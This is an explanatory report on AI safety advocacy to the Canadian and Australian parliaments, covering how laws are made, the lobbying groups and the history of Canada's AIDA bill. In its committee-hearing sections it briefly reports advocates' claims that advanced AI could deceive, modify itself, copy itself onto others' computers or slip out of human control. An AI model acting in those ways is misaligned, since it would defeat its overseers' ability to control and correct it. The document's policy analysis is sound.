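# AI safety advocacy to legislators in Canada and Australia

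## How AI law is made in Ottawa and Canberra, and who lobbies on AI risk

Since 2022, citizens, researchers and a few small non-profit groups in Canada and Australia have tried to get their parliaments to legislate on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of them fear severe or catastrophic harm, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon, or one that its makers can no longer control. Those who seek rules mainly for that reason are known as AI safety advocates. They worry most about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have many uses. Some advocates also want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all tasks.

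AI safety advocacy in Canada centred on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of a government bill that died in January 2025, and then moved to committee studies and a campaign for a ban on superintelligence. In Australia it centred on "mandatory guardrails", ten legal duties that the government proposed for high-risk AI in 2024 and dropped in 2025. In 2026 the Australian government turned to a new plan for binding duties on frontier AI companies. In both countries, a handful of ministers mostly decided whether there was an AI bill at all.

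### Ministers, cabinets and backbenchers

In Canada and Australia, as in Britain, the prime minister and other ministers sit in parliament and hold office for as long as they can win the important votes in the lower house (the House of Commons in Ottawa and the House of Representatives in Canberra). Party discipline is strict. The Australian Labor Party, in government since 2022, requires its members to vote as its caucus has decided. So whether a bill passes the lower house usually depends on whether cabinet supports it.

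Most of the bargaining happens before anyone outside government sees the text of a bill. According to the Library of Parliament (2025), a Canadian department that wants a law first writes a Memorandum to Cabinet, consults the other departments affected, and revises the draft. A cabinet committee reviews the memorandum, and the full cabinet must ratify the committee's report. Drafters then write the bill in English and French, and the minister and the government's House leader check it against what cabinet agreed. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Making Federal Acts and Regulations* also lists cabinet approval to draft as a required step. Australian ministers also need policy approval from cabinet or the prime minister before the official drafters start work.

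This means advocates have the best chance to shape a bill before its text is released for comment, when the process is least visible. By the time the text is released, several departments have already negotiated its scope, and a minister who wants to widen it may have to reopen those negotiations.

A minister's bill goes through three readings in each house, and the second-reading vote is on the bill's principle. In Canada the bill then normally goes to a committee of MPs, which hears witnesses and then debates, amends and votes on the text clause by clause. AIDA went to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU). In Australia committee hearings on a bill are common but not automatic, and Senate committees hold most of them.

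A backbencher, an MP who is neither a minister nor an opposition spokesperson, can introduce a bill too, but it has a poor chance of becoming law. Canada draws lots for the few slots available, and in both countries a private member's bill can't spend public money without the government's consent. The spending rule is a serious obstacle for AI bills because a regulator needs funding every year, as does an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually with no power to enforce rules.

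Backbenchers have more success questioning ministers, lobbying colleagues in their own party, moving amendments in committee and proposing subjects for study. INDU's 2026 study of AI began with such a proposal. At the first hearing, the Conservative MP Raquel Dancho thanked a member of the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs only in Quebec, for bringing the study forward (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026).

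The government also has some control over how long parliament has to pass a bill. In Canada, the prime minister can ask the Governor General, the Crown's representative, to prorogue parliament, which ends the session. Every government bill that has not passed dies, and committees stop work. The next session can revive a bill at the stage it had reached if the House of Commons agrees, but a new government may not want to. AIDA died when parliament was prorogued. Australian bills more often die at an election, when the House of Representatives dissolves. In both countries, a longer consultation makes it more likely that the session will end before the bill passes, a risk that supporters of long consultations tend to overlook.

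### An appointed Senate and an elected one

Both parliaments have a Senate, but the two are very different. Canada's 105 senators are appointed on the prime minister's advice and can serve until they turn 75. They can legally amend or reject almost any bill, but they seldom hold out for long against the elected House. They do have time, however, and many of them sit outside the party caucuses.

Canadian Senate committees have spent a fair amount of time on AI. The Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology (2026) was taking evidence on AI's impact in February 2026, and the Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2026) records an April hearing on AI in the communications sector. Another Senate committee opened a study of AI, human rights and economic security. None of this work produces law directly. A notice to AI safety researchers, *Canada's Senate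 is studying AI's impact in Canada*, argued that they should still take part because most parliamentarians had a limited understanding of AI and the study would inform how senators judged later bills.

Australians elect their 76 senators by a proportional system that lets in small parties and independents. The government rarely has a Senate majority, so it needs votes from the opposition or the crossbench, the senators who belong to neither side. Any senator can move that a committee inquire into a subject. If the opposition and enough crossbenchers vote for the motion, the inquiry goes ahead even if the minister opposes it. Crossbenchers can't pass the motion without one of the large parties. The Senate can also amend or block government bills, but it can't make a minister write one, and a bill that starts in the Senate must still pass the House, which the government controls. The elected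 Senate therefore gives Australian advocates a better way to get a public hearing than Canadians have, but only a slightly better way to get a law passed.

### Where a citizen can get in

Writing to an MP is the easiest way to lobby, but the results vary a lot. Two directors of the campaign group PauseAI Australia described their experience in comments under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an essay by da Rui and Fournes, who lead the group's parent organisation. One director spent about six hours on a first cold email. At the meeting that followed, a politician's staffer said that frontier AI was outside the MP's responsibilities and that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. But a volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending a single letter. These are anecdotes from people who are recruiting, but the staffer's remark is believable, because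 few of the many people who tell pollsters they worry about AI write to anyone about it.

A petition puts an issue on the record. In Canada, a paper petition to the House needs 25 valid signatures from residents, according to the instructions on Elizabeth May MP's *Label AI Content Petition*, and there is no minimum age. An MP has to present it, so Michael Chong MP's *Guidelines for submitting petitions* advises people to show an MP the draft before they collect signatures. In Australia, even a petition with few signatures can get a ministerial reply. In September 2025, PauseAI Australia ran an electronic petition that asked for compulsory independent safety evaluations of frontier AI and a treaty to pause its development. It drew 168 signatures, and the industry minister replied, declining both requests and pointing to voluntary measures.

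Written submissions, which Canadians usually call briefs when they go to a parliamentary committee, contain more detail. Who asked for them matters a good deal.

Ministers control their departments' consultations, and officials choose the questions, set the deadline and decide what to do with the answers. Some groups use consultations on other subjects to raise AI safety. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission by the Australian charity Good Ancestors, answered a Home Affairs paper on cyber security that barely mentioned AI, and asked for an AI safety institute and an Australian AI Act. Home Affairs had allowed a month for replies. Other groups refuse to take part. When Canada's AI minister ran a 30-day consultation on a national AI strategy in late 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which studies digital threats to human rights, joined an open letter rejecting it. Citizen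 Lab (2025) reported that the signatories called the consultation a "facade for manufacturing consent" and wanted a longer deadline, a rewritten survey and a more representative task force.

Parliamentary inquiries are run by committee members, including those from opposition parties. Submissions and hearings are mostly public. Canada's House of Commons accepts briefs from any person or organisation, whether or not they appear as witnesses. Appearing is harder because, as the House warns prospective witnesses, committees typically settle their witness lists at the start of a study. The government doesn't have to follow the committee's final report.

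Testimony is short. When INDU opened its AI study on 9 March 2026, three witnesses appeared together and had up to five minutes each. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada asked for an immediate moratorium on the latest AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Another witness, a university vice-president, talked mainly about computing infrastructure. Members then asked questions party by party, starting with six minutes for Dancho, and the chair cut the last slot because the meeting had started late. Having a white paper helped Tessari L'Allié's group make more of its five minutes, because Dancho used part of her time to ask about the paper's proposal for a permanent task force on human-level AI, chaired by the prime minister.

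### The groups that lobby on catastrophic risk

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada) started in 2022 from a couple of local meetups and incorporated in April 2023. It describes itself as the first civil society group in the country to do this work. More than 700 people have signed up to volunteer, and it has one full-time employee, Tessari L'Allié. Its revenue in 2025 was C$80,000, double the year before. On 1 September 2025, its bank account was empty and Tessari L'Allié's three credit cards were at their limit. By the time he described this in 2026, donors had given or pledged C$150,000 for the year.

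The group is short of money partly by choice. Its founders decided against grants from the large American funders of AI safety work because foreign money would damage their credibility in Ottawa, and because charities couldn't pay for the group's core political activity anyway. The group usually publishes a white paper each year, emails it to MPs and officials, and uses the replies to get meetings and invitations to testify. A former adviser to a Canadian senator said they had thought the organisation was bigger.

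Good Ancestors, the closest Australian counterpart, was lobbying on AI by 2023. In 2025 it put about 80% of its effort into AI safety and the rest into pandemics and other global catastrophes. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, spent 15 years in and around the Australian public service, and he works with at least three experienced colleagues. Good Ancestors did take American money, and Open Philanthropy's *Good Ancestors Policy Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* records two grants from that US foundation totalling $582,000 over two years. Per year, that is several times what AIGS Canada raised in 2025. Good Ancestors tries to get less than half of its funding from any one donor.

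It divides its work into an "inside game" of briefing ministers, advisers and MPs and an "outside game" of media and alliances with churches, unions and others. It reports that officials have told its staff they had heard similar ideas from other sources.

Some of those other sources may not be very separate. Australians for AI Safety is a banner for open letters and joint submissions that Good Ancestors helps to organise, and Sadler speaks for both. It appeared in July 2023 with a letter to Ed Husic, then the minister responsible for AI, announced in its *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*. A year later, Australians for AI Safety (2024) gathered more than 40 experts behind a submission to a parliamentary inquiry. At the 2025 election, it added emails to local candidates. The experts who sign are real and independent, but a reader counting submissions shouldn't treat Good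 Ancestors and Australians for AI Safety as two organisations that reached the same view on their own.

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in Britain in 2023. The group requests meetings with every lawmaker it can and tells them directly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, reported a total staff of fewer than 15, with one person in Canada. That person is Samuel Buteau, a former safety scientist at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. By its own count, ControlAI briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, and Buteau alone met 34 of them in February 2026. Its Canadian campaign asks for an international prohibition on superintelligence.

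PauseAI, an international volunteer movement that began in 2023, wants a treaty to pause the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. According to da Rui and Fournes, the whole organisation had spent under $600,000 in three years and, when they wrote, had enough money to last until October 2026. *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, a PauseAI newsletter from November 2025, lists the Canadian chapter among groups that had "recently formed".

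PauseAI's Australian chapter became a non-profit in 2025. Its core team of ten volunteers together work about 45 hours a week, and it funded itself until it received its first grant, of US$5,000, in 2026. It says it has met more than 20 federal and state politicians. Many of the politicians named in its monthly log sit in the Australian Capital Territory's assembly, the local legislature for Canberra, which has no vote on federal law.

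These groups disagree about why legislators don't act. Miotti thinks most lawmakers don't act because they have never heard the case, and that many are persuaded after one meeting. Da Rui and Fournes think lawmakers can believe the case and still do nothing because no voters are asking them to act. They cite a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but wanted to see more public support first. AIGS Canada has tried both approaches, depending on who was prime minister. If Miotti is right, a country where 120 legislators have had the briefing should start to act, whereas da Rui and Fournes's explanation implies that its legislators will make sympathetic statements and do little else.

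### Safety advocates, rights groups and industry

Safety advocates were not the loudest voices calling for AI laws for most of this period. Civil liberties, digital rights and consumer groups also want legislation, but they focus on present harms such as biased welfare or immigration decisions, surveillance, scams and lost work. In Canada they include the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, whose petition asks for AI legislation that puts human rights first, and OpenMedia, which helps people write to their MPs. Many of the Canadian groups backed a "People's Consultation on AI" as an alternative to the government's own. One participant, quoted in ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI*, warned that refugees and immigrants faced the gravest risk from automated government services. In Australia, Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA) makes similar arguments, and the Australian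 Greens' *Protect Australians From AI* campaign calls for a comprehensive AI Act because of lost jobs, copied creative work and secret automated decisions.

Industry bodies mostly argue that a small market with stricter rules than the United States will get new products later and lose investment to places with looser rules, and that existing privacy, consumer and safety law already covers much of what new rules would address. OpenMedia, an opponent, calls industry lobbying on these issues "deafening and constant", and companies certainly have more lobbying staff than anyone else in this debate. Their argument has had some success in Australia, where *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a turn from planned guardrails towards productivity and the use of existing law.

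The Tech Council of Australia and Microsoft estimated that slow adoption of AI would bring the Australian economy 61% less value than fast adoption. Industry and safety advocates both accept this figure but disagree about what it implies for regulation. Industry can take it as a reason to regulate lightly. Good Ancestors cites it in its Home Affairs submission as a reason to regulate, alongside a University of Melbourne finding that only 36% of Australians are willing to trust AI. It argues that people are slow to use a technology they don't trust, and that credible rules would build trust. That is plausible, but the two figures show only that trust is low and delay is expensive. It remains unclear whether a new law would raise trust enough to outweigh companies' compliance costs.

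Safety advocates and rights groups overlap more than their rhetoric suggests, and both want legally binding duties. John Pane, chair of the rights group EFA, described voluntary guardrails as "just barely a step above no regulation", and EFA asked for an Australian AI institute and compulsory risk assessments in high-stakes fields such as healthcare. In its *Safe and responsible AI* submission, the safety group Good Ancestors Policy asked the government to address misinformation and algorithmic bias as well as "rogue AIs", and to set up an Australian lab to assess AI systems.

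Rights groups and safety groups disagree about what the tests should look for and who should carry the duties. A rule on biased hiring software applies to the employer or the vendor, while a rule on loss of control has to cover the developer of the underlying model, usually a company in California or China, and may have to apply before the model is on sale. Few rights groups ask for a halt to frontier development. Members of the safety groups are also divided. One PauseAI Australia director estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances with AI, but said that the chapter still works to keep its message to politicians on extinction.

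## Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the first responses, 2022 to 2023

Canada's government wrote the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before AI Governance and Safety Canada had incorporated. François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, tabled it on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, the *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022*. The first two parts would have replaced the federal consumer privacy law and set up a tribunal for privacy appeals. By the end of 2023, Champagne had proposed rewriting most of AIDA's duties and adding new ones for general-purpose AI.

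### The bill as tabled

AIDA covered businesses that design, develop, supply or run AI systems in trade between provinces or with other countries. It exempted federal institutions and any product or service under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies.

Most of the duties applied only to high-impact systems, and a company had to assess for itself whether its system was one. If it was, the company had to set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output, check that they worked, and publish a plain-language description of the system. It also had to tell the minister if use of the system caused material harm or was likely to. "Harm" covered physical or psychological injury, property damage and financial loss, but only to individuals. "Biased output" meant, roughly, unjustified discrimination on a ground that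 Canadian human rights law prohibits.

These duties were hard to judge because the bill left the criteria for a high-impact system, its central term, to regulations that cabinet would write only after parliament had passed the bill. Cabinet would also decide what the risk measures had to include and who could act as an auditor. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* noted that the bill didn't define "serious harm" and left the definition of "material harm" to regulations. The Green MP Elizabeth May asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" in a March 2023 debate recorded on openparliament.ca.

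The government tried to answer that month with a guide to the bill, the *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. It listed kinds of system that interested the government, such as facial recognition, content recommendation, self-driving cars and software that screens job applicants. It also gave a timetable for the first regulations: six months of consultation, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft, and three months before the rules took effect. AIDA would therefore come into force no sooner than 2025, and at least two years after the bill passed.

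The bill gave the minister nearly all the enforcement powers. He could demand records, order an audit at the company's expense, and make a company stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. He could, but didn't have to, appoint a senior official in his department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner to help him, and he would choose which powers to delegate. That department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), also promotes the AI industry. The companion document defended the arrangement by arguing that early enforcement decisions would shape policy, so enforcement and policymaking had to stay close together. That argument is reasonable for a new regulator's first few years, but nothing in the bill made the arrangement temporary.

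A company that breached the bill's main duties risked a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. It could defend itself by showing that it had taken due care. The bill also allowed administrative penalties, which a regulator can impose without a trial, but these too depended on later regulations.

Separately, AIDA created three crimes that applied to any AI system, high-impact or not. The first was knowingly using unlawfully obtained personal information. The second was releasing a system with intent to defraud the public. The third, and the most relevant to catastrophic risk, was knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious harm. Prosecutors could bring that charge only if the harm had happened. The offence might have deterred some careless releases, but it gave nobody the power to stop one in advance.

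### The minister's amendments

When INDU began its study of the bill on 26 September 2023, Champagne told the committee that the government was considering amendments. He sent an outline of the amendments on 3 October and the full text in a letter on 28 November. In the letter, he wrote that the most consistent request from MPs and others had been for more clarity (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023).

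In late September 2023 he launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The government presented it as a stopgap until AIDA took effect. Companies that signed promised to follow six principles: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness. These involved steps such as assessing how people might misuse a system and developing ways to detect its output. Early signatories included the Toronto model developer Cohere and the telecoms company Telus. The code set no penalties for companies that broke it.

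The November amendments replaced the blank definition of a high-impact system with a list of seven classes of use:

1. decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal
2. decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and in what order
3. the use of biometric data to identify people or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
4. moderating and ranking content on search engines and social media
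5. health care and emergency services, except for medical devices, which another law already covers
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals
7. assistance to police

Cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation, after considering how severe and widespread the effects might be, including those on human rights and society. The list answered the complaint about vagueness but did little to address concerns about catastrophic risk. Every class covers uses of AI that make decisions about people or shape what they see, so a model that could help design a pathogen doesn't fall into any of them.

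Such a model could still come under the new duties for general-purpose systems, which the amendments defined as systems designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes. Champagne justified these duties by citing the "societal-scale risks" of systems that so many people use, with disinformation as his main example.

The amendments also delayed companies' duties until a company put a system or model on the market or into commercial use. The original bill covered the design and development of AI systems in the course of trade, although the companion document said that research was not a regulated activity. Champagne wanted to match the European Union's AI Act on this point, and companies had an obvious interest in experimenting freely. But some of the accidents that safety advocates fear could happen in a laboratory before a model goes on sale, when the amended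 bill imposed no duties.

Champagne's amendments would have moved the job of investigating companies from the minister to the Commissioner, who could enter business premises, copy data and test AI systems. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the Commissioner would have to refuse and explain why in writing. The Commissioner would also publish an annual report. However, the office would stay inside ISED, and only the minister could order a company to fix or withdraw a system. If the post was vacant, the minister would do the Commissioner's job.

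*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, by three lawyers, Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice (2023), merges the original bill with Champagne's amendments, which makes it easier to see what he left unchanged. The definition of harm still covered only individuals, and the national security exemptions and the fines stayed. The original bill set fines for any breach of sections 6 to 12. Champagne put the duties for general-purpose systems into those sections, so chatbot developers would have faced the same maximum fine of 3% of global revenue.

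### What a chatbot developer would have owed

Take a company that trains a large language model and offers it across Canada as a chatbot, which it runs itself.

| Stage | Bill as tabled, June 2022 | With the November 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Working out which duties apply | Assess whether the chatbot meets high-impact criteria that cabinet has yet to write | The chatbot counts as a general-purpose system |
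| Before release | If high-impact: set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate risks | Assess the effects of foreseeable uses, mitigate the risks, test the mitigations, include features for human oversight, make best efforts so that people can recognise AI output, and have a third party assess compliance |
| At release | If high-impact: publish a description of its uses and the mitigation measures | Publish a description of its capabilities, limitations and risks |
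| While people use it | If high-impact: monitor the mitigation measures | Keep testing the mitigations, have humans oversee the system, and tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise |
| When something goes wrong | If high-impact: notify the minister of actual or likely material harm | If the system has caused serious harm, or the safeguards against it don't work, stop running it until new measures are in place, and report to the Commissioner |

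Under the original text, a chatbot company's obligations depended almost entirely on whether cabinet's criteria for high-impact systems covered chatbots. If they didn't, the company would have had to do little beyond recording why its product wasn't high-impact and following some rules on anonymised data. The companion document said that developers of general-purpose systems would need to document and address risks of bias and harmful content, but this was only a statement of the government's intentions, and a later cabinet could have written the regulations differently.

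The amended text was much stricter. It required a qualified third party to assess general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, before release, but not other systems, such as hiring or policing software. A significant update would also count as a new system, so if a new version of a chatbot created different risks, the company would have to repeat the pre-release steps.

Safety advocates would probably have most wanted to keep the duty to stop. It required a company to shut its system down if its safeguards against serious harm turned out not to work, even if nobody had been hurt yet. According to Champagne's explanatory notes, this includes "near misses", where luck or outside intervention prevented the harm.

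The amended bill still fell well short of a law on frontier AI. Companies did not need government approval to release a system. The bill set no threshold for computing power or capability, so the same duties applied to the strongest model in the world and a small company's modest one, unless cabinet used its new power to write different rules for different categories. It did not list dangerous capabilities to test for, such as help with biological weapons. The required risk assessment covered foreseeable uses of the system. That wording would include a terrorist's use of a chatbot, but a company could dispute whether a model acting against its operator's wishes is a "use". Much would still have depended on the regulations, which under the amended bill would also have set how companies had to carry out many of these steps.

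### The letter urging MPs to pass the bill

The government held no public consultation before it tabled AIDA. *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023), by the Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, research centres at two Canadian universities, says the bill surprised the policy community. It contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which had many channels for discussion during drafting. Even Teresa Scassa, a law professor on Champagne's AI advisory council, complained about the lack of consultation.

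The Canadian Chamber of Commerce welcomed Bill C-27's changes as long overdue on the day the bill was tabled, according to CTV News' *Privacy bill sets out rules on use of personal data, artificial intelligence* (2022). By the spring of 2023, however, executives at AI startups and at large firms that use the technology were warning that AIDA left too much to later regulations and could discourage innovation. In parliament, the Conservatives wanted the AI part split off and completely rewritten. The New Democrats were willing to send the bill to committee, according to the debate summary in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022).

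On 18 April 2023, with the bill still at second reading, researchers and executives published an open letter, circulated by the AI institute Mila, asking MPs to pass AIDA before the summer. Hemmadi (2023), in *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa's proposed AI law*, counted 78 signatories, including Mila's scientific director Yoshua Bengio, several professors, partners at the law firm BLG, and the chief executives of the AI companies AltaML and Canvass AI. Another signatory, the engineering professor Graham Taylor, told GuelphToday (*U of G prof joins call to regulate use of AI quickly*) that a country so strong in AI research should also lead on regulation.

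News outlets quoted two versions of the signatories' text. IT World Canada's *Canadian experts urge Parliament to pass AI law fast* quotes them asking MPs to "strongly and urgently support" AIDA. The other version omits "urgently" and adds that improvements will come in committee. In both, the signatories call the bill "directionally sound". They argued that a short law with detailed regulations could adapt as AI changed, and that moving early would bring business to Canada.

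Bengio had signed a different letter the month before, from the US-based Future of Life Institute, which asked AI labs to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. According to BetaKit's *Academics, CEOs push for AI regulation*, the signatories of the milder Mila letter named discrimination, misinformation, harm to mental health and job disruption as risks, and added that "other critical risks will most likely arise". Bengio, Canada's best-known voice on AI risk, was therefore backing AIDA largely for reasons that a digital rights group could have shared.

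This letter was mainly a joint effort by Champagne and his allies to lobby parliament, so it should not be counted as outside pressure on the government. The signatories may still have meant every word. A few days earlier, Champagne had called an "emergency meeting" of his advisory council, which Bengio co-chairs. In an email seeking signatures, which Hemmadi obtained, a Mila executive wrote that the minister had "solicited the support of [the] Council on Bill C-27". Mila is also one of three institutes in a federal AI programme worth nearly C$569 million. The email listed Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, and the heads of National Bank and Cirque du Soleil as supporters, but none of them signed the published version. A Mila spokesperson said that Hinton had withdrawn and that the organisers had decided to limit the list to people in the AI sector.

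Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, replied at once in *Why the Government Should Hit the Regenerate Button on Its AI Bill* (2023). He counted at most 43 sitting days before the summer break, which he considered far too few for hearings, a clause-by-clause review and passage through the Senate. He also objected to putting three bills into one, because a witness who knew both privacy law and AI would have five minutes to cover all of it. He wanted the government to scrap AIDA, concentrate on privacy and hold a proper consultation on AI. He was right about the calendar. MPs sent the bill to committee that same month, according to the law firm Fasken's bulletin *Bill C-27* (2023), but the committee didn't begin its study until late September.

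The more important disagreement is about regulations. Scassa told IT World Canada that parliament was "being asked to sign a blank cheque", and that writing regulations isn't especially quick. The government's two-year timetable supports her on speed. But the signatories also had a fair point. In June 2022 hardly anyone in Ottawa was thinking about chatbots, and a bill with a detailed list of systems would probably have left them out. Under AIDA as tabled, cabinet could have added them without a new law. Whether that is a strength depends on how far one trusts cabinet, which could just as easily have kept the category narrow under pressure from industry.

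### Requests to start again

On 25 September 2023, the day before INDU began its study, 45 civil society groups, experts and academics released an open letter asking Champagne to take AIDA out of Bill C-27. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *Canadians deserve to be protected from AI overreach* (2023) summarises their reasoning that neither AI nor privacy would get enough of the committee's time if they stayed in the same bill. At a minimum, the signatories wanted the law to recognise privacy as a fundamental right, tighten its definitions, and cover government, including the security agencies, as well as business. They also wanted wider consultation, and they wanted ISED to share control with others. Their *Joint letter of concern* argues that it was inappropriate for a department with a mandate to develop the AI industry to have sole charge of regulating it.

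The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy made a similar case in more detail, after a roundtable in October with more than 30 people from universities, civil society and industry. They were responding to Champagne's outline, before he released the full amendments. They welcomed the idea of listing high-impact systems but worried that the list might be too specific and leave out AI in financial services and immigration. They wrote that the law should ban software that infers a person's state of mind, a practice researchers have called pseudoscience, rather than just classify it as high-impact. They asked parliament to appoint the Commissioner, and they wanted "harm" to include harm to groups and communities. Election interference, for example, may leave no individual who can show a loss. An AI safety advocate could make much the same argument about damage to a whole society,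 although neither centre did.

Champagne's amendments met some of these requests. They clarified the definitions, and the classes for courts and police would cover commercial products sold to public bodies, though public bodies themselves remained exempt. He did not move the Commissioner out of ISED, end the security exemptions or hold a new consultation.

About two weeks after the amendments came out, 12 organisations and 18 individuals wrote to INDU. According to ICLMG's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation*, they asked MPs to split the bill, hold a full public consultation that ISED did not control alone, and redraft AIDA. They pointed out that the amendments ran to 38 pages, about as long as the original, and arrived after many witnesses had testified. The complaint was fair, because those witnesses had spent their few minutes on a text that the government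 was about to replace. Champagne could reply that he had added the detail because critics, including some of these groups, had asked for it, and he warned that failing to act would leave AI systems unregulated in Canada "for many more years".

### AI Governance and Safety Canada's brief

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada) instead wanted to keep the bill and strengthen it. In early November 2023, the group sent INDU a 22-page brief, which it described in *AIGS submits comprehensive Bill C-27 recommendations* as the most comprehensive and forward-looking brief on AIDA so far.

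The first part of the brief argued that Canada needed an AI law, citing changes in AI, actions by the EU and the United States, and gaps in existing Canadian law. The second part proposed three sets of amendments. The first would replace the single high-impact category with four tiers of risk, with baseline definitions and duties in proportion to the risk. The second would close what the group called critical loopholes, and the third would give government the authority, agility and capacity to govern AI effectively. The group promised to provide exact wording for the bill once the minister's own amendments were public.

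These proposals stem from worry about where AI is heading. In a later press release, *AIGS launches new Coalition for Responsible AI*, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié argued that human intelligence stays the same while AI keeps getting better, so AI is bound to overtake people at everything eventually. That argument supports a law only if progress will continue until it covers every domain and people will struggle to control systems more capable than they are. People who accept both assumptions will care more about whether the regulator can keep up than about whether the first list of high-impact systems is complete. Anyone who rejects either assumption can still want rules on biased hiring software, but has less reason to want a regulator with the power to act quickly on systems that don't exist yet.

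The group's position on the bill itself was closer to that of the rights groups than this difference suggests. The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also wanted several levels of risk, similar to the EU's four categories, which range from banned uses to uses with no new duties. The main disagreement was about timing. The rights groups thought a bad law would be hard to fix later and were prepared to wait for a better one. People who expect AI to overtake human ability put a high value on an imperfect bill already in committee, because a few years of consultation could use up much of the time available for regulating AI.

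The idea of duties for general-purpose AI had appeared in the companion document in March, and Champagne told INDU about them on 3 October, a month before the group submitted its brief. The brief therefore can't have been the reason he added them. At most, it could have influenced the details of the November text or the changes MPs might still make in committee.

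## The committee hearings on the Act and its end, 2023 to January 2025

INDU heard witnesses on Bill C-27 from 26 September 2023 to 14 February 2024 and began its clause-by-clause review in April 2024. When the bill died in January 2025, the committee had not got past the privacy provisions or voted on any clause of AIDA.

When the hearings began, Champagne had sent only an outline of the amendments he had promised. In October 2023 the Conservative MP Rick Perkins asked how witnesses could testify if nobody could see the legal wording. Brian Masse of the New Democrats called the situation "a train wreck for no reason", according to IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*. Scheduled witnesses were phoning MPs to ask what they were supposed to talk about. Champagne sent the wording for the privacy parts later that month, but AIDA's didn't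 arrive until late November, so only witnesses who appeared in the last eleven weeks of hearings could discuss it.

### Amend the bill and pass it

Tessari L'Allié appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 29 January 2024. Starting from his group's usual premise, that AI will sooner or later outperform people at everything, he warned of two dangers. The first was misuse. If a human can design a weapon of mass destruction, he argued, a smarter system can too, and the wrong people may get hold of it. The second was loss of control. Such a system can out-compete people, he said, so if it came to treat them as a threat, "we will not be able to stop it".

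Better reasoning doesn't by itself give a system money, machines or access to a power grid, and the second argument doesn't explain how the system would get them. Tessari L'Allié added that research at the top AI labs suggested that very intelligent systems may behave adversarially unless developers take precautions, but he named no studies. He also said that many leading experts expected human-level AI in as little as two to five years, and that engineers at frontier labs put the chance of someone building it in 2024 at 5 to 10%.

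Besides a law, he recommended a central AI agency, investment in research on AI governance and safety, Canadian support for global talks, and a national conversation about AI. The conversation would be partly about work. He admitted that nobody knows what people will do once AI does everything better, and he wanted a law that could slow down some capabilities while the country thought about it.

Tessari L'Allié liked Champagne's amendments, especially the new duties for general-purpose systems. He mainly objected that the list of high-impact systems covered only uses. He argued that some abilities are dangerous however a system is used, such as the ability to improve itself or copy itself onto other people's computers. He also wanted the law to cover research and development, because thieves can steal a model before it goes on sale.

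In November his group had promised exact wording once Champagne's text was public, and it delivered on 1 March 2024, two weeks after the last witnesses. AIGS Canada's *Feedback on the Minister’s amendments and updated recommendations* (2024) came with a marked-up copy of the whole act and asked for five changes:

1. add dangerous capabilities, such as active deception and unprompted self-modification, to the list of high-impact systems
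2. remove the exemptions for government, national security, political parties and open-source AI
3. let the AI and Data Commissioner make regulations instead of cabinet, with a parliamentary office to oversee the work, an independent AI minister, or both
4. move the list of regulated companies into a schedule, so that the government could add hardware suppliers later
5. make the most senior person in each organisation legally liable, as a Quebec law already does

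The group described these edits as simple and achievable. They may have been simple to draft, but the second would have put Canada's armed forces and spy agencies under an AI regulator, and it's hard to imagine any government accepting that as a late committee amendment. In the covering letter, the group asked MPs not to give up on AIDA, arguing that Canadians "do not have the luxury of waiting for another bill".

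Yoshua Bengio, who had much more standing, made a similar case on 5 February. The letter he had signed in April 2023 focused on harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Ten months later he talked mostly about national security and superhuman AI, which he now thought possible within two decades and perhaps within a few years. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 108* (2024), he said that an imperfect law was better than none because regulators could adapt the rules later.

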